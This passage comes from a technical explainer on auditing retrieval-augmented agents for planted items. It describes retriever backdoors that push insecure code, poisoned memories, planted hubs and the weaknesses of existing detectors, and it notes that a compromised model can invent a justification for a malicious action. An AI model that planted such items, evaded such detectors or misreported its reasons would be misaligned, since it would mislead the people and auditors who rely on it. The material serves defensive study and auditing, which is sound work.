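where *P* picks out the part that lies along the chosen features' directions. Suppose the bias is zero, the query is (1, 0) and the document is (0.8, 0.6), giving a similarity of 0.8. Removing the first coordinate, which the document shares with the query, lowers the similarity to 0. Removing the second raises it to 1, because what remains points exactly the same way as the query.

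When Cai and colleagues removed the shared features, similarity fell on all seven datasets they tried with the embedding model e5-large. Keeping only those features raised it. Removing or keeping directions that two vectors share will almost inevitably have some effect of this kind, so the comparison with an ordinary autoencoder is more informative. With the same number of features removed, their method lowered similarity more on average than the autoencoder did. The test applies to the whole set of features, so it doesn't prove that any single one mattered.

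Xetrieval also produces more specific explanations than an ordinary autoencoder. For a question about Karl Marx's account of profit, the ordinary autoencoder described the match as economic theory with conceptual frameworks, while Xetrieval listed surplus value, wages and the distribution of income. To find these details, Xetrieval uses small networks that take a document's embedding and predict the embeddings of a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers. Its autoencoder then extracts features from all four vectors.

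An auditor should treat the extra features with care. In the Marx example, two of the three were inactive in the document's own embedding and appeared only in the predicted vectors, which the search never used. The editing test gives some reason to include them, because a direction can contribute to an embedding even when its feature is inactive in the code. But because the small networks learned from ordinary documents, they might respond to a planted vector that no text produced by predicting the summary of an ordinary document, which would make a strange match look reasonable. Cai and colleagues didn't test planted items.

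### Looking for a general preference

Explaining one match at a time won't reveal a preference that has only a small effect on each of thousands of queries. In *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for consistent changes in feature activations between original queries and versions with added text that improved the search results. For each feature, they divided the average change in activation over 2,000 pairs by the standard deviation of the change. A feature that rises by 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 3, while one that rises by 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.5.

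They then shifted the model's internal vector along the directions of the highest-scoring features, without changing the text of new queries. On one of four test collections, TREC DL 2019, this raised the ranking score of a small Qwen3 embedding model from 58.4 to 59.1 out of 100. Using randomly chosen features gave 58.3, and shifting the vector away from the highest-scoring features gave 57.8. The highest-scoring features therefore had a small causal effect on the ranking. On MS MARCO, the score rose only from 36.35 to 36.37.

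An auditor could adapt the method by comparing customers' queries with copies that contain one extra word, such as a brand name. If the extra word raises the same feature in almost every pair, that would suggest the word has a general effect. The auditor would then need to apply the same push along the feature's direction to show that the feature affects which documents the agent receives.

In Dong and colleagues' study, reconstruction lowered MRR@10 only slightly, from 30.49 to 30.43 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a loss of 10% to 20% in Park and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models, autoencoders and tasks. Park and colleagues searched the full collection, while Dong and colleagues reranked 1,000 candidates that a keyword search had already found. The planted passages that Zhong and colleagues studied never appeared in keyword results, so a reranking test like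 Dong and colleagues' would have left them out.

### Tracing a match through the network

Activation patching looks for the part of a network that produces an effect. It needs two versions of one document that differ in a single respect, and a query to compare them with. Suppose the query is "refund for damaged parcel". One version of a short page ends with a meaningless filler word, and the other ends with "refund". The filler keeps the two versions the same length, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. In the procedure that Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MechIR*, built into a software package, the model then runs three times:

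1. It processes the page with the filler, which scores 0.60.
2. It processes the page with "refund", which scores 0.70. The software saves the output of every internal component.
3. It processes the page with the filler again, but the software replaces one component's output with the saved one. If the score rises to 0.68, that component carries enough information to restore 80% of the difference.

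The researcher repeats the third run for each component. The main components of interest are attention heads, which move information between words. A typical model has a dozen in each layer.

In embedding models, this has given mixed results. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) traced the effect of repeating a query word to four heads in the first four layers. Patching all four restored the full difference in score, but only for documents that were already relevant. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) confirmed only three of the heads and found that their effect could turn negative when the word was in a different place. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) also found that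 the heads' effect depended on where the word was placed. Parry and colleagues found the effect spread across many heads, with none standing out. They suggest this is because an embedding model never processes the query and the document together.

Rerankers do process them together, and there the findings are clearer. Parry and colleagues saw several heads respond consistently to added query words. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, went further with a reranker based on MiniLM. BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search that rewards repeated query words with diminishing returns, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. Lu and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which isolates the direct connection between two components, and traced a similar calculation through the reranker:

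- Thirteen heads in the early and middle layers compare the query's words with identical or similar words in the document.
- Two later heads spread information about the rarer query words across the whole query.
- Four heads near the end combine the results into a score, and most of them concentrate on rarer words.

The model's table of word vectors stores how rare each word is. Editing a word's entry to make it count as rarer generally raised the scores of documents that repeated the word, which is evidence that the stored rarity affects the scores.

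Lu and colleagues also checked how much of the reranker's behaviour this account covers. Across 12 datasets, a simple formula built from these parts had a median correlation of 0.84 with the reranker's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. A correlation of 0.84 leaves roughly 30% of the variation unexplained, and they didn't examine the layers between the attention heads.

These results could help an auditor find out why a reranker moved a page from tenth place to first, for example because it repeats the customer's words. They don't explain why the embedding model put the page on the shortlist. Deleting words from the page is usually a quicker way to find that out than patching. If removing one odd phrase from the page on phone cases lowers its similarity from 0.81 to 0.45, the auditor knows that the phrase was responsible, even without knowing which heads processed it. Neither method can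 explain a vector that someone wrote directly into the index, because the embedding model didn't produce it.

### When the embedding model itself has changed

All these methods describe the embedding model as it is, even if someone has tampered with it. Suppose someone has altered its training so that a certain word shifts a text's vector towards refund questions. An autoencoder trained on that model's embeddings would probably show the refund feature as active for a text containing that word. This would be accurate about the vector, so the auditor would notice the problem only by reading the text and seeing that it has nothing to do with refunds.

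Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, studied this problem in a system that retrieves code examples for a language model. They altered the retriever so that it favoured insecure examples carrying a hidden marker when a query contained a common word, such as "file". Ten such examples made up less than 0.05% of the collection, but at least one reached the top five results for 37% to 51% of the targeted queries in the main tests.

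On other queries, the altered retrievers had a mean reciprocal rank (the same kind of score as MRR@10) of 0.657 to 0.669, compared with 0.614 for the unaltered one. Measuring ordinary accuracy therefore would not reveal the attack, and a team comparing models on a standard test might even have preferred an altered one. With the attack, 29% to 41% of GPT-4o's answers to targeted queries contained a security flaw, up from 18% without it. These rates are approximate because a language model judged which answers were insecure. In a check against human reviewers, it caught 71% of the real flaws and wrongly flagged 23% of the safe answers.

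The study also tried three existing detectors on the planted examples:

| Detector | What it examines | Planted examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Groups among the altered retriever's vectors | 55–75% |
| Spectral signature | Outliers among the altered retriever's vectors | 0% |
| KillBadCode | Unusual words in the code | 55–70% |

These rates overstate how well the detectors work. KillBadCode flagged harmless words that some of the planted examples happened to contain, never the hidden markers, and it flagged exactly the same words in a clean collection. Li and colleagues measured only the share of planted examples that activation clustering caught, and flagging half of all examples at random would catch 50% of them. The two detectors that read the retriever's own vectors come closest to a direct test of looking inside an altered retriever, and neither result is encouraging.

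Scanning the model instead of the documents may work better. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a scanner for the text encoders of models that link images and text. It works without information about the trigger word or the training data. Across 3,600 altered and harmlessly fine-tuned models, it reached an F1 score of 89.9%. This score falls when the scanner misses altered models or flags clean ones. The result may not hold for text retrievers, although their encoders are similar.

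### Simpler checks on the model

The shop can first check where its embedding model came from by downloading the model from the original developer and comparing the file's checksum with the published one. A match rules out changes made after publication, but the developer could still have been dishonest or careless. The check is most useful when an unfamiliar account has uploaded a model to a public site as an improved version of a well-known one. Li and colleagues consider this the most realistic route for an attack.

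If no trusted copy of the model exists, the auditor can compare its rankings with those of an independent embedding model. Two honest models often disagree about the order of good results, so a low overlap between their top tens means little. It is stranger if one model puts an item in its top ten and the other ranks it below a thousand others. The auditor could proceed like this:

1. Embed the whole index and 2,000 logged queries with both models.
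2. List every item that the shop's model ranks in its top ten and the independent model ranks below 1,000.
3. Look for words, items or sources that recur in the list.

Suppose the list has 60 entries and 40 come from queries containing the word "invoice", which appears in 3% of all queries. We would expect about two by chance. Either the shop's model treats the word unusually or the independent model handles it badly, and reading a few of the retrieved items should show which.

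The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger to make this comparison, but the queries have to include it. The words that Li and colleagues targeted each appeared in 6% to 8% of queries, so a sample of 2,000 would contain about 120 to 160 examples of each. A rare phrase could easily be missing. The second model also has to be independent, because two models fine-tuned from the same altered original could share the fault. Li and colleagues didn't try this check, so its detection rate is unknown. Its clear advantage over an autoencoder is that its baseline for normal doesn't come from the suspect model.

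### What is known about detection

No published study appears to have tested whether sparse autoencoders or activation patching can detect planted items, hubs or altered retrievers. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of models.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders to recognise images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. The method compares each image's features, at several layers of the network, with the average features of the class the classifier assigned it to. With one classifier, it separated ordinary from unusual images with an average score of 92.4, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 89.4 for the best existing method. With another classifier, the gap was only 0.3 points. A threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted between a quarter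 and a third of the unusual ones.

Karmacharya and colleagues found that the intermediate layers held useful information that the final layer had lost. An index stores only the final output, so an auditor looking for similar signs would have to run the texts through the model again. They also named the features and found that the names fitted ordinary images better than unusual ones. The same kind of check might expose an altered embedding model by flagging texts that have a refund feature but never mention refunds. However, nobody had designed the unusual images to deceive the classifier.

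Reconstruction error is another candidate. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the assumption behind it, that a limited set of features can rebuild normal data accurately but not anomalies. A vector that no text produced might combine properties that never occur together, and an autoencoder would then reconstruct it poorly. But *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct some anomalies well, even ones far outside the training data, and so miss them.

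Hubs planted at an empty centre give a particular reason for doubt. In the simplest case, the bias equals the collection's centroid *c*, and a planted vector of length 1 points in the same direction. If it activates no features, its squared error is (1 − ‖*c*‖)². Ordinary vectors lie at an average squared distance of 1 − ‖*c*‖² from the centroid, and Park and colleagues' autoencoders left 11% to 19% of that distance unexplained. Taking 15%:

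| Length of the centroid | Squared error of the planted vector | Average squared error of ordinary vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The planted vector's error is unusually large in the less crowded space but unusually small in the crowded one, so an auditor who looked only for large errors would miss it there. The embedding model produces a planted text's vector in the usual way, so its error may be ordinary, and genuine documents on new subjects may have large errors. Until someone measures the error on real planted items, the idea that it can reveal them remains a hypothesis.

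### A fair test

A useful experiment would compare each interpretability method with the simple check that an auditor would otherwise use:

| Test cases | Harmless controls | Simple check to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hubs | Natural hubs with similar hub rates | Hub counting |
| Items that only a rare phrase retrieves | Small groups of specialised documents | Measuring distances to neighbours |
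| Vectors that don't match their texts | Vectors that differ only by rounding | Embedding the text again |
| Altered embedding models | Models that someone fine-tuned honestly | Comparing rankings with an independent model |

Natural hubs are the most important control, because a method that only recognises central vectors would flag both kinds of hub, and the retrieval count already finds those. The experiment should also include the raw embeddings, to show whether the features add anything. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) uses this design for a related task, finding the poisoned training documents behind a language model's behaviour. It compares autoencoder features with raw activations on 100 poisoned documents among 12,800 clean ones, with control queries that lack the trigger.

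The researchers should train the autoencoder on a clean collection and fix every threshold before the final test. They should set the thresholds using some types of attack and report results on others, since a real attacker won't be limited to the types in the benchmark. Reviewers should check the same number of items for each method, such as 50 from an index of 100,000. The most informative result would be how many planted items a method finds within that limit that hub counting misses.

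The test also needs enough cases. If a method catches 9 of 10 planted items, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to nearly 100%. If it catches 45 of 50, the range narrows to 78% to 97%. For altered embedding models, each model counts as one case, however many queries the researchers run on it.

A separate trial could measure whether explanations help reviewers. Two groups would judge the same mixture of planted and natural hubs without knowing which were which. Both would see the text, its source and its hub rate, and one group would also see the named features. If that group made no better decisions, the features would only add reading time. The group might even do worse, because a plausible list of shared subjects could persuade reviewers to release a planted page.

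## Testing whether a retrieved item changed the agent's action

An unusual vector can explain why an agent read an item, but it doesn't show that the item changed what the agent did next. The language model may have ignored the item, as it did in Leong's tests when the task was a compliance report. Or another retrieved item may have contained the same message, so the agent would have acted the same way without this one. To test whether the item changed the action, the auditor has to rerun the task with and without it.

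Asking the agent why it acted is no substitute for testing whether a retrieved item changed its action. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that a compromised model can invent a justification for a malicious action.

Old logs are rarely enough to determine whether a retrieved item changed the agent's action, either. Suppose every search returns three memories and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Each memory might add 10 percentage points to a baseline of 50%, or the memories might add nothing to a baseline of 80%. Every session fits both explanations because the agent always retrieves exactly three memories. In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) proves that no number of such sessions can establish what a single memory contributes, and that they can at best show how memories compare with one another. Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks in 55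 configurations, and none of them determined the value of any memory. On one collection, varying how many memories the agent retrieved, and which ones, raised the share of memories with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. A replay varies retrieval in a similar way without experimenting on customers.

### Running the task again

The auditor starts from the log record of the original session and freezes the language model, its settings and instructions, the tools and the index. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, also freeze the list of retrieved items, so that the retriever can't bring in something new when they remove one. The auditor then runs the task many times in each of four conditions:

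| Suspect item | What the language model reads | What a comparison with the first row isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The original results | – |
| Removed | The other items only | The effect of the item's text |
| Replaced | The other items, plus the next-ranked one | The effect of the item being in the index, including what it displaced |
| Moved | The original results, with the item at another rank | The effect of its position |

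Suppose the page on phone cases ranked first for the customer with the broken parcel, and the refund policy just missed the results. The share of runs in which the agent issues a refund might follow either of these patterns:

| Page on phone cases | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 10% | 10% |
| Removed | 12% | 55% |
| Replaced by the refund policy | 60% | 60% |
| Moved to last place | 10% | 35% |

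In pattern A, removing the page makes almost no difference, so its text had little effect. The page did harm by taking the refund policy's place among the retrieved documents, and an auditor who only removed the page would have missed this. In pattern B, the other documents already give the agent enough information to issue a refund, but something in the page's text stops it, especially when the page comes first.

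The tool calls should run in a sandbox, a copy of the shop's systems where they have no real effects. Otherwise 90 replays could issue 90 refunds. The runs would also interfere with one another, because after the first refund the order would already be marked as refunded. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tests alternative actions from a copy or reset of the original state, and *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's steps without side effects. For tasks that are hard to reset, such as browsing live websites, *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to predict the outcome, which is weaker evidence than an actual rerun.

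The auditor should compare actions as well as answers, since an agent can write the same reply whether or not it issues a refund. A method by He and colleagues compares tool calls in three stages. It checks whether the same tool appears in both runs, then whether its arguments match once formatting differences are removed, and only then asks a language model whether the remaining differences matter. The researchers also found that an agent may make several calls in one step during one run and spread them over several steps in another. An auditor comparing whole runs should therefore match the full set of calls rather than match them step by step.

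### How many runs to make

Suppose the shop has a second agent that orders stock. It picks the phone-case supplier in 50% of runs when it reads the supplier's page and in 30% when it doesn't. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.46}{0.04} \approx 90$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the page had no effect, there would still be a 5% chance of a false positive. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if the true rates are 50% and 30%. If the agent picks the supplier in 45 of 90 runs with the page and 27 of 90 without it, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 34.

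Smaller effects need many more runs. Distinguishing a 40% action rate from a 30% rate takes about 350 runs in each condition, so finding no difference after 90 doesn't show that the page had no effect. The auditor should also choose the number of runs and the action to count in advance, because stopping as soon as the difference looks significant produces more false alarms.

These 90 runs all use one purchasing task. To find out whether the page affects purchasing in general, the auditor needs many different tasks, each run with and without the page. Ten runs of each of nine tasks don't count as 90 independent observations, for the same reason that Leong's 141 successful attacks didn't.

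### Testing many suspects

A scan may produce 20 suspects. If none of them has an effect and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each suspect must then pass at the 0.25% level, which raises the number of runs needed from 90 to about 170.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of any false finding. The auditor sorts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the item had no effect) and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. Suppose the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.05. The auditor would confirm only one suspect under Bonferroni's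 limit of 0.0025, but all three under the rising limits of 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075.

Another option is to screen all 20 with a few runs each and retest the strongest ones. The retest needs fresh runs, because some suspects will have passed the screening by luck.

### Items that act together

Removing one item at a time fails when two items have the same effect. Suppose two supplier pages both state that the shop never refunds phone cases. The agent issues a refund in 60% of runs when neither page is in its context, and in 10% when one or both are. Removing one page leaves the rate at 10%, so each page appears to have no effect.

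A Shapley value avoids this by adding the items in random orders and averaging the change each one makes. Whichever page comes first lowers the rate by 50 points and the other changes nothing, so each gets a value of −25 points. Yang and colleagues tested this on 745 cases with faulty memories planted among an agent's records of long conversations. In the 285 cases with two redundant faults, removing one memory at a time identified 12.3% of the faulty memories, while estimated Shapley values identified 83.2%. Hiding the identified memories restored the correct answer in 6.3% of these cases with the first method and 68.4% with the second. Across all 745 cases, another method, ProxySPEX, found the exact set of faulty memories more often than Shapley values did (54.2% against 47.0%) but restored the correct answer slightly less often.

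Retrieved items can also affect the agent's action only in combination. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one text stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another stating that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie, so testing each by itself would miss both. Removing either text while keeping the other would reveal its role.

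Three retrieved documents give only eight combinations, so the auditor can test them all. Five documents give 32 combinations and ten give 1,024. A fractional factorial design reduces the work by testing a balanced selection of the combinations. *MemTrial* (2026) uses one to estimate the effects of four factors from 8 of their 16 combinations. But each estimate also includes any effect that arises only when the other three factors combine, so the auditor has to assume that this effect is negligible.

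### Tools that trace an answer to its passages

When the context holds dozens of passages, attribution tools can help decide which to replay. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of sentences and records how the probability of the original answer changes. It then fits a linear model that gives most sentences a weight of zero, and the remaining weights show which sentences mattered. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method is meant to identify text that caused an answer, which may differ from text that supports it. If the model misreads the refund policy, for example, the policy caused the wrong answer without supporting it. In tests with hidden instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

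TracLLM searches in groups. It scores groups of passages, discards the weakest, splits the rest in half and repeats until single passages remain. Wang, Zou and colleagues compared it with other methods on PoisonedRAG attacks, with five planted passages per question in the collection and 50 passages retrieved:

| Method | Share of planted passages found | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each passage in turn | 24% | 32.5 |
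| Ask the language model to cite its sources | 74% | 0.9 |
| ContextCite | 83% | 179.5 |
| Show the model each passage alone | 87% | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144.2 |

Removing passages one at a time did badly because any one planted passage could usually produce the wrong answer by itself. Showing the model each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM in about an eightieth of the time. That makes it a sensible first check, though it would miss passages that work only in combination. Citations were much less reliable when the planted text contained instructions, identifying only 16% to 22% of it.

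*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each word draws on the others. The method averages the highest weights in each passage over random subsets of the context. On HotpotQA, it found 95% of the planted text in about 10 seconds, while TracLLM found 80% and took more than 100 seconds. If the agent's model is closed, an open model can be used instead, but the weights then show how the open model processed the text, and the agent's own model may have relied on something else.

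*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which prompts a language model to judge whether each retrieved text encourages the wrong answer. It removes those that do and repeats the search until the top-k contains only texts judged harmless. Its judgements were 97.4% to 99.6% accurate across three attacks and three collections. The system then reruns the original question, and if the same error returns, it rules out planted text as the cause. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a later system, RAGOrigin, which narrows the search to a few dozen texts, scores each one's responsibility for the error and sets the cutoff separately for each case.

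RAGForensics achieves its high accuracy on attacks that push a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't trace attacks that cause random errors. It would probably also fail to flag the page in pattern A, whose text doesn't argue against refunds. A tool that examines only the retrieved passages can't attribute the agent's action to a missing refund policy, so the auditor still needs the replay in which the next-ranked item replaces the suspect item.

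Long records of an agent's actions are harder to judge than single answers. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) cites a benchmark on which general-purpose language models had difficulty identifying the exact step where a task went wrong.

### When a model relies on its memory

Looking inside the language model can offer a clue about whether it used what it retrieved. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as the models extracted facts from conversations, decided whether to add or change a stored memory, and answered questions from memory. For each operation, the researchers switched off the ten internal features that seemed most important and compared the effect with that of switching off random ones.

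Switching off the features for answering from memory clearly lowered the probability of the model's answer in models with 4 billion or more parameters, but had no detectable effect in the smallest model. The smallest model still answered 34% of questions correctly, so it may have used its memories in a way the method couldn't detect. The study held attention fixed and traced only the other main part of the network.

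In the larger models, extracting facts and answering from memory shared a cluster of features near the end of the network. Mao and colleagues gave the models memories that contradicted what they had learned in training, then adjusted this cluster. In the 14-billion-parameter model, strengthening the cluster made the remembered answer more likely, and weakening it made that answer less likely. In the 8-billion model, only weakening worked cleanly, and in the 4-billion model, any large change was disruptive. In the 8-billion model, the same adjustment had the opposite effect when the facts were presented as ordinary context instead of memories. A replay should therefore keep each item's original labels and formatting, because the model may treat a memory differently from a document with the same text.

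Mao and colleagues also used the features to identify which operation had caused a wrong answer. They were right in 76.2% of 193 failures, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full record, a difference of about six cases. Accuracy fell to 70.4% in the largest model. For now, the method can suggest where to start a replay, but the replay is still needed.

### Rewritten memories and long tasks

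An item's effect can outlast the session in which the agent read it. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the supplier's page on Monday and saves a note recommending the supplier. On Friday it retrieves the note and places an order. Removing the page from Friday's replay changes nothing, because the agent didn't read it that day. The auditor has to restore the memory to its state before Monday and replay both sessions in order:

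| Version | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The agent reads the page | The agent can retrieve the note |
| Without the page | The auditor removes the page | The agent can retrieve whatever it saved on Monday |
| Without the note | The agent reads the page | The auditor removes the note |

If the supplier's share of orders falls by the same amount in both altered versions, the page affected the orders through the note. If the share falls only when the auditor removes the page, the agent probably also stored the recommendation somewhere else.

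Rewriting can also destroy good information. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the smallest model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. Changing Friday's search results could not restore a fact lost this way, so the auditor needs the earlier versions of each memory.

Random variation builds up over long tasks. If each of 30 steps has a 3% chance of departing from the original run, about 60% of replays will take a different path when nothing has changed. He and colleagues avoid this build-up by keeping the agent's earlier actions fixed and rerunning only the next step. This isolates the item's direct effect on one decision but misses effects that develop over several steps, so the auditor also needs some full replays. The auditor can check the whole procedure by comparing two batches of unchanged runs. If they differ by more than chance would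 explain, something other than the suspect item is varying.

### After a confirmed effect

The shop should first quarantine the item, keeping a copy as evidence. Yang and colleagues treat faulty memories more mildly. They hide a memory only for the affected query, because another task may need it, and then check that the task now succeeds. This approach suits an outdated note better than an item someone seems to have planted. A replay can't show which of the two an item is, since an honest mistake can change an action as much as an attack can.

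The auditor then traces who or what added the item and examines everything else from the same account or import. To find other affected sessions, the auditor searches the retrieval logs for the item's identifier, lists the memories the agent saved in those sessions, and looks for later sessions that retrieved those memories.

Suppose the supplier's page reached the purchasing agent in 600 sessions. If the replay's rates apply to all of them, the agent chose the supplier about 300 times and would have chosen it about 180 times without the page. About 120 orders would be due to the page, but the replay can't identify which ones, so the shop would have to review all 300.

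Finally, the auditor does new runs of the original task on the cleaned index. The item that replaces the removed one in the results may also be planted, and memories derived from the removed item may still be influencing the agent. If the supplier's share stays near 50%, the shop hasn't yet removed the cause.
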